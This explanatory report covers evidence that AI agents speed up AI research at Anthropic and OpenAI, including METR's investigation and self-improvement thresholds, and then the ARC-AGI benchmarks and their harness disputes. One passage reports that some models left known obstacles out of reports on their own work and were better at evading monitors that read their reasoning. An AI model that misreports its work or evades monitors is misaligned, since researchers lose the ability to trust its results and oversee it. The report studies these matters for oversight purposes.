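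Anthropic made these ratings largely with its own models, which is a weakness because a model might overstate what a model did. However, the same bias in February and August would have inflated both figures, so it alone would not explain the rise. The rise would be suspect if Anthropic had changed the rating model or how its staff recorded their work.

Even a perfectly accurate share would not show how much faster the research goes. A rule known as Amdahl's law gives the connection. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

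overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or lower, because people have to supervise the work that Claude leads.

Claude writes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. More agents would not help much with this. Anthropic would have to make review faster or let some code through with less review.

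### Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed, as well as how much they do. In its November update to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI gave these estimates for tasks that agents complete on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a large improvement in seven months, and it comes from real work, where goals are often less clear than in a benchmark. But a research project is usually a chain of such tasks. If a project consisted of five tasks of two to four hours each, and success on one did not affect the others, agents would complete all five without help about 2 per cent of the time (0.46⁵). A person who checks the work after each task and fixes the failures can therefore contribute far more than their share of the hours suggests.

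The averages also conceal large differences between kinds of work.

| Task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents do badly at inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users, perhaps because it has to be fast and work with a lot of existing software. Monitoring a training run, by contrast, mostly means noticing when a number goes wrong. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for research infrastructure.

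OpenAI estimates both whether the agent succeeded and how long a person would have taken, so a mistake about either can change these figures. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do as the models improved. Suppose, for illustration, that agents succeed at 80 per cent of monitoring tasks and 20 per cent of coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a tenth of the tasks and coding the rest, the overall success rate is 26 per cent. If monitoring rises to four tenths, the overall rate rises to 44 per cent, although the agents are no better at either kind of task. Researchers could instead have handed over harder work as they came to trust the agents, in which case the published rise would understate the improvement.

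The September report counted tasks as successful even when a researcher had to correct the agent. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. According to TechRadar, researchers have to supervise agents closely because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to fix.

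The rates would look much lower if OpenAI required reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents can succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which had published a similar chart. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates from general benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, and a specialist working on familiar code might be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which may be due to the messiness of real projects, where nobody has written down exactly what a correct solution is.

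### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI has a set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, for deciding which safeguards a model needs. They include two thresholds for AI self-improvement. In the version of April 2025, a model counts as High if its effect is comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, and a model can reach it in either of two ways:

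- It is a superhuman research scientist.
- It brings about an improvement as large as the one between two generations of models in a fifth of the time this would have taken in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

The High level therefore concerns how much a model helps people. Only the Critical level describes recursive self-improvement without human help, and its second test is based on the pace of progress instead of the model's abilities.

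On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and determined that only Astra meets the High threshold. Astra was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used to assess High from those it ran only for information. The card also has a section of tests for Critical for biology and cybersecurity, but not for self-improvement.

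Despite this finding, Astra is not reliable enough to work unsupervised. It managed to launch only 35 per cent of training runs, a rate that would be unacceptable for a mid-career engineer. But an agent can try again at once, and a researcher can have sixteen working in parallel, as more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers did by October. Many unreliable agents could raise a researcher's output as much as one reliable assistant, provided that checking the work takes much less time than doing it.

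The work of these models may be harder to check. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If an agent reports that an experiment succeeded but omits that it had to skip part of the data, a researcher may build the next experiment on an invalid result. Laboratories that automate more of their research could therefore need more oversight while their staff have less time to provide it.

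OpenAI does not appear close to the second route to Critical either, judging by its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on this version since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. That is about 17 per cent faster, while the threshold requires progress five times as fast.

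### Research questions without a known answer

For most of the tasks in OpenAI's figures, a researcher knows what is wanted. Many benchmarks of research ability also give the model a defined goal. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data of a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a prerequisite for research, but in this benchmark someone else has already chosen the question and shown that it has an answer.

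Kirgis and colleagues removed that help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions that other researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their findings, and those researchers then judged the papers and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

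Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and people who have answered a question themselves may judge a different answer harshly, though they are also best placed to see what a paper has missed. The result fits what OpenAI's staff said, that people are still better than their agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining specialist agreed but was not at all sure this would last.

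The study is good evidence that an agent can do competent engineering and still produce poor research. It is weaker evidence about how long that will last, partly because the models it tested were older than those OpenAI and Anthropic were using by October.

### From more code to more research

Several people have tried to estimate how much more researchers get done with AI. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used this figure to estimate the total effect. Kwa (2026) assumed each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and tried several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output.

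A formula that economists often use shows how such an estimate can work. It treats research as

output = code^*a* × other work^(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the importance of code. If the amount of other work stays the same and *a* is one third, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If *a* is one half, output rises 2.8 times, and if it is one fifth, only 1.5 times.

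The weak point of the estimate is its assumption about the code. People write less code when writing it is tedious, but an agent that writes thousands of lines in a minute has no such reason to be brief. If half of the new code were padding, or was written for experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running, the true increase would be fourfold, and output at *a* = ⅓ would rise by a factor of 1.6. Kwa presented the conclusion as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

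Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in the company's informal polls, putting their gain from the newest internal model at around twelve times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and one person's gain does not produce an equal gain for the company.

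An earlier claim of a fourfold gain had already met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what the claim would mean if taken literally. Anthropic's present situation would have to be worth as much to it as having no AI help but having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The author considered this very unlikely. A programmer who finishes one piece of code in a quarter of the time may sincerely report a fourfold gain while overlooking the rest of the working day.

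OpenAI instead asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. This is probably a better method, because it makes people think about what they would lose. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. Someone who would give up 40 per cent of their team thinks that six people with agents do at least as much as ten without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. But the question was hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that all team members are equally productive, whereas a team could choose to lose its least productive members.

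### METR's investigation of Anthropic

All these estimates concern people's output. METR tried to find out whether the models themselves were improving faster. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

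Anthropic then gave METR far more access than outsiders normally get. From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed about 15 staff and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency, the amount of code, and agents' running costs. METR does not accept payment for such work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay by thezvi, quotes extensively from METR's report, which came out on 5 November.

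METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

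METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own, which had stayed below a sustained doubling, at 1.5 times or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 times in that for Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher number because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. From the released models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that the public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

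METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI supplied about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. People were still in charge, since METR's interviewees said that AI helped mainly as an assistant and seldom made contributions of its own.

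There are several reasons to doubt the size of the effect:

- The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved less on others.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.
- Anthropic was partly catching up with the leading models, as Naam points out, and it is easier to catch up than to lead.
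- The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that the scaling of training compute had not accelerated, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

The comparison with OpenAI makes the third and fourth points more persuasive. OpenAI's researchers also use agents all day, yet its own index has risen only about 17 per cent faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the field. The two comparisons have different baselines, so 1.17 and 1.9 are not directly comparable. But if agents had doubled the pace of research wherever people used them heavily, one would expect a clearer sign at OpenAI.

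Outsiders cannot settle the question with the public report, because Anthropic edited a document of about 100 pages to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but argued that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could guide other developers. His reason is plausible, but the cuts leave readers relying on METR's judgement.

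### Whether a doubling leads to the next one

Even if METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, this does not show that the process is self-sustaining. In the growth model used earlier, an explosion depends on *k*, the further improvement that each improvement leads to, and a single measurement of the pace is not enough to determine *k*.

A laboratory might make one unit of progress a year at first, then two a year once its AI tools have improved by two units. Its pace after that depends on how much each further two units of improvement adds.

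| Effect of each further two units | Pace after 1, 2 and 3 more rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They double the pace | 4, 8, 16 | The rounds take 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the pace becomes infinite after 2 years |
| They add 1 to the pace | 3, 4, 5 | Roughly exponential growth |
| They add half as much as the previous round | 2.5, 2.75, 2.88 | The pace never exceeds 3 |

All three laboratories look the same today. To tell them apart, METR would need to see how the next few models affect the pace, separately from the effect of growth in computing power and staff.

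The limited evidence on whether bottlenecks will slow progress is mixed. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it considered a further acceleration a serious risk. It was not confident in this view, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic cut the analysis behind METR's finding from the public version. OpenAI expects that tasks which are hard to automate will take up a larger share of researchers' time, and that computing power could become more of a constraint as other bottlenecks ease.

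Naam has estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. If an explosion starts at *k* = 1, this estimate puts *k* between 0.1 and 0.2, so all the later improvements together would add only 11 to 25 per cent to the first. METR's findings are hard to reconcile with such a weak loop if AI accounts for most of the acceleration, but less so if Imas and Garicano are right about spending.

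At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents cost four times as much in October as in mid-August. If agents get more done mainly because laboratories run more of them, the self-improvement loop depends on how fast spending can grow. A better model does not by itself provide the money, though one that did the same work more cheaply would help.

### What researchers expect next

The laboratories expect faster progress. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. Alongside the September report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned about the dangers of acceleration and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Anthropic's safety policy includes a "dramatic acceleration" threshold, which Ajeya Cotra of METR thought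 the company had already crossed, based on her colleagues' report.

Some well-informed people have underestimated the pace so far. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But a forecast that proved too low is little reason to believe the highest one. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is more cautious. It considers the existing evidence insufficient to measure automated AI research or forecast its course, and says that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out.

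Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. He concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation by the end of that year was plausible. The result depends heavily on the choice of curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, as it did from February to August 2026, Claude will lead about half of the work in February 2027 and all of it in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, a pattern that new technologies often follow as they spread, gives more than 90 per cent in February 2027. Both curves are too steep if the remaining tasks are harder to automate than the first 25 per cent, which they may be.

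## ARC-AGI: testing how efficiently a system learns something new

A laboratory that wants its models to do more of its research can train them on research tasks. If their success rate rises, they have become more skilled, but they may be no better at learning kinds of work they weren't trained for. François Chollet, who had called an intelligence explosion implausible in 2017, based a definition of intelligence on this distinction in 2019. He also published a set of puzzles for testing intelligence in this sense, which became the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark.

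### Skill and what went into it

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can buy skill at almost any single task. They can build in knowledge of the task, or they can give the system an enormous amount of practice, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero's 44 million games of chess. A system with unlimited help of either kind can become very good at one task and still fail at a slightly different one. Chollet therefore wanted to measure how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into new skill. In simplified form, for a task that the system learns to a required standard,

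intelligence = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The terms mean the following:

- Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the practice shows. It is 0 if doing well in practice is already enough to do well in the real task, and close to 1 if practice gives almost no hint of what the task will require.
- Priors are the share of the necessary information that the system already had at the start, from its designers or from earlier training.
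- Experience is the useful information the system receives while it learns, in the same units. A repeated lesson counts again only if the system has forgotten it.

The full formula also accounts for skill level and averages over many tasks. Chollet defined all three quantities using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no method can calculate in general, so the formula serves mainly as a guide to designing tests.

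Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game equally well. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Intelligence on this task | 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.2 | 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5 |

Program A started with built-in tactics from similar games, but it retains little of what it is shown and has to be shown it again. Program B started with much less built in and learned faster. The two play equally well, but by Chollet's measure B is two and a half times as intelligent.

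An earlier definition would rate them the same. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up an agent's expected reward in every environment a computer could simulate, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. A high score requires learning, because no designer could store answers for all these environments. But the formula counts only results, so an agent gets no credit for starting with less knowledge.

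The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether Chollet's definition captures the whole intuitive idea. A scientist who learns slowly but eventually makes deep discoveries would do badly on his measure. The definition is better suited to judging whether a narrow system is becoming general, because a general system has to learn skills its designers did not anticipate. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that this definition makes general intelligence a matter of degree.

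### A puzzle and a game

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a grid has at most 30 × 30 cells and ten colours, and each puzzle has two to six examples of an input paired with the correct output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

One possible rule is to keep only the largest shape. In the first example, the input might contain a red shape of nine cells, a blue one of five and a green one of three, while the output contains only the red shape. This fits both "keep the red shape" and "keep the largest shape". If the largest shape in the second example is blue and only that shape remains, then only "keep the largest shape" still fits.

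Chollet designed the puzzles to require only what he called core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that solvers would start with similar prior knowledge. Each puzzle also has a different rule, which limits the value of practice. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or use a rule that depends on context.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. According to *Schema* (2026), it has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests and 55 private ones for a competition. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

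In a game called cd82, the player has to reproduce a target picture, shown in the top left corner, by rotating a container to the right position and then dipping it to pour paint. Each action has its own control. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 failed. It had identified how to rotate the container by its fourth action and how to pour the paint by its sixth, but it never worked out that it had to rotate first and then pour to match the picture.

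### Counting actions

A player could eventually finish many of these games by trying everything. To prevent this, ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, scores players by how few actions they need in a game they have never seen. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that efficiency could also mean using less data, time, computing power or risk, and chooses the number of actions as a single measure that people and machines can share. If people need *h* actions for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is

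(*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that takes twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels also count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, and an AI finishes only the first two, taking twice as many actions as people. It gets 0.25 × (1 + 2) / 15, or 5 per cent, so an AI can make some real progress and still get a very low score.

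For the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the baseline for each level as the median number of actions among players who completed that level. This leaves out people who got stuck, so the baseline is probably somewhat stricter than a typical participant's performance.

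ARC Prize had used a stricter baseline at first. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. If the second-best player took 10 actions and the median player 15, an AI that took 20 would score 25 per cent against the second-best player and 56 per cent against the median player.

ARC Prize also states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that people solved every game, not that each person solved them all. The human figure for ARC-AGI-2 has a similar meaning, because ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved in two attempts or fewer.

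### How the scores rose

In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November. Part of the progress came from methods that ARC Prize (2025) calls refinement loops. In these, a system proposes a rule, often as a short program, runs it on the examples, checks which cells are wrong and revises it. The examples show whether a change has helped, as the tests do in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

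ARC-AGI-3 has no worked examples to check a rule against, and models did very badly at first. The best score at release was 0.37 per cent, and an April revision of ARC Prize's paper reported 0.50 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave those two models 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. Both often mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5, for example, mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball and a paddle. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Scores then rose quickly.

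The table's July figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The latest results on the standard harness come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
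| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores probably rose more abruptly than the underlying ability, because finishing a game, like finishing the coding agents' tasks, can require several things to go right at once. ARC Prize saw something similar in the replays, where leading models that understood a game's mechanics usually played about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games AI could finish.

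Not every model that did well on ARC-AGI-2 also did well on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on the first but only 2.55 per cent on the second. Evidently, a model can be good at finding rules in a set of examples without being able to find them by exploring.

### The two harnesses

The adapter column comes from a dispute in July. ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI ran the model again with two settings from its own programming interface and got 38.3 per cent. One setting kept the model's reasoning between actions. The other, compaction, summarised older material when the record grew too long, whereas the official harness cut it off. In a video accompanying OpenAI's *How enabling two settings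 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model finishes all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first.

Since ARC Prize runs the semi-private games itself, OpenAI presumably used the public ones. Its 38.3 per cent is then not directly comparable with the official 7.8. (This would also explain why OpenAI's title speaks of tripled scores, when 38.3 is almost five times 7.8.)

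Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. He allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided that the company reports them and their cost, but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. A test with Duke University had shown the problem with such harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that people had written for one game, scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. In Chollet's terms, the harness supplied priors, and the people who wrote it had done the learning.

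ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. In the standard harness, every company's model uses the same simple interface and can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between actions and can use compaction. The table shows some of GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

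| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider's adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

The headline figure of 99.9 per cent is the best of several runs, but every adapter run scored at least 96.7 per cent. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did much better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs also used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

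The standard result is better for comparing companies' models, and it also tests whether a model can identify what it will need to remember. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under these conditions. The adapter result is better evidence of how well a model learns a game when it has a working memory. It also seems the fairer comparison with people, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

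Mixing adapter and standard-harness scores exaggerates progress. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. On the standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months. The choice of harness can also change the ranking, as GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 with the adapter but lower without it.

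### Evidence of learning during a game

One argument that Astra learns generally is that it could not just recall solutions to the 55 semi-private games, because ARC Prize has not published them. (They are only semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the games to the company that runs it.) With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and averaged 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments.

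Astra's notes partly show how it did this. For each game, it used a compact shorthand to record object positions, rules and planned moves. In one line, it planned to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract a second to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. MuZero had also learned models of its games, but from far more play. Astra built its models within a single game, without any change to its weights.

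But this learning happens within a prompt, so none of it carries over to the next game. A person would probably get better at exploring new games after playing fifty.

### Preparation for the format

Keeping the test games secret does not stop a company from training its models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic has not explained the improvement. It could have used reinforcement learning on other puzzle games to reward exploring and working out rules, without using the actual test.

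Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Witness, gives some support to this explanation. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with two other models, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, where the rules combined in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

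Some models had probably been trained on ARC data for the older puzzles too. Models receive those grids as digits, with a fixed digit for each colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, reports that some models used the right colours in their reasoning without being told which digit stood for which colour.

Cognizant's model has 75 million weights, a tiny number by current standards, and its developers trained it from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. It solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, so a high score on that version doesn't require a broadly capable system. It solved only about 17 per cent in ARC-AGI-2, which is what one would expect from Chollet's argument if the model's skill depends heavily on practice.

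ARC-AGI-3 also differs from Chollet's definition in ignoring how much a model has practised beforehand. Suppose two models each finish a new game in 50 actions, but one has practised on 10,000 similar games. By Chollet's formula, the practised model is less intelligent because its training adds to its priors. ARC-AGI-3 gives both the same score because it counts only the actions in the new game. The human baseline also leaves out the participants' years of experience with games and everyday objects. To apply the full definition, ARC Prize would need to know what each company trained its models on.

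### Search at high cost

Extensive search explains less of the result. A program that tries every possible move in the game itself uses many actions and so gets a low score. A model could instead try out moves in its reasoning, where they don't count as actions, but only if it has worked out enough of the rules to predict what each move will do. Astra scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to none, which also suggests that it did not depend on very long deliberation.

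The cost is still high. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus if they finished. So Astra was more efficient than people in actions but much less efficient in money. Neither comparison is more correct, but ARC-AGI-3's score reflects only the first.

Search can also be cheap if people supply good knowledge to guide it. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules using hand-written pattern-matchers. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Like EURISKO, it succeeded partly because of the language its authors gave it to search in.

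The evidence fits a mixture of general learning and preparation. Models learned the rules of games they had never seen in few actions, but at least some of them had probably practised on games of roughly this kind, which would make the rules easier to guess. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed. A test in a new format would help, especially when first released, because general ability should carry over to it immediately, unlike most preparation for the old format. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test in March, and every model scored below 1 per cent. But it also required exploration, which the older puzzles had not, so the low scores do not show that the earlier progress was only preparation.

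### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize also runs competitions under much tighter limits than it sets for commercial models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that entries to the ARC-AGI-3 competition run offline on hidden games, with one graphics processor and nine hours. Entrants therefore cannot win by spending more on computing or by calling a large commercial model.

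ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85 per cent, the target set in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent. According to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, Chen came second, 1.40 points behind, and a team from the chip company NVIDIA finished 11.86 points behind Chen. ARC Prize did not award the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

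These results make it much harder to argue that high scores need enormous computing budgets. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence, because the entrants knew the format and spent months building systems for it, but they could not tailor those systems to the hidden games. ARC Prize reported that one prizewinner from earlier in the year had found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard.

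One prizewinning paper is also relevant to the dispute about harnesses. Alexis Fox and her co-authors gave a model a record of everything it had seen and done, which it could search with code. This helps with memory in general, without providing information about any specific game.

### What a perfect score leaves open

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had this ability. It repeated the point after Astra's result, when some people were claiming that AGI had arrived, saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The benchmark's games are small, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. Someone learning to run a business has to cope with chance, other people's plans and goals that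 nobody has spelled out.

ARC Prize said its series is meant to measure the gap that remains between current AI and AGI. A test that models have mastered can no longer do this, so ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, the new test concerns the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and coming up with new ones. That could be harder to score, because the designers of a puzzle or game know the answer in advance, but they can't already know the answer to a problem that requires a new idea.

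ARC Prize is also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement. This would require letting a system carry something from one game to the next, then checking whether it had become faster at learning new games.

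## Scoring breadth: ability profiles, time horizons and real work

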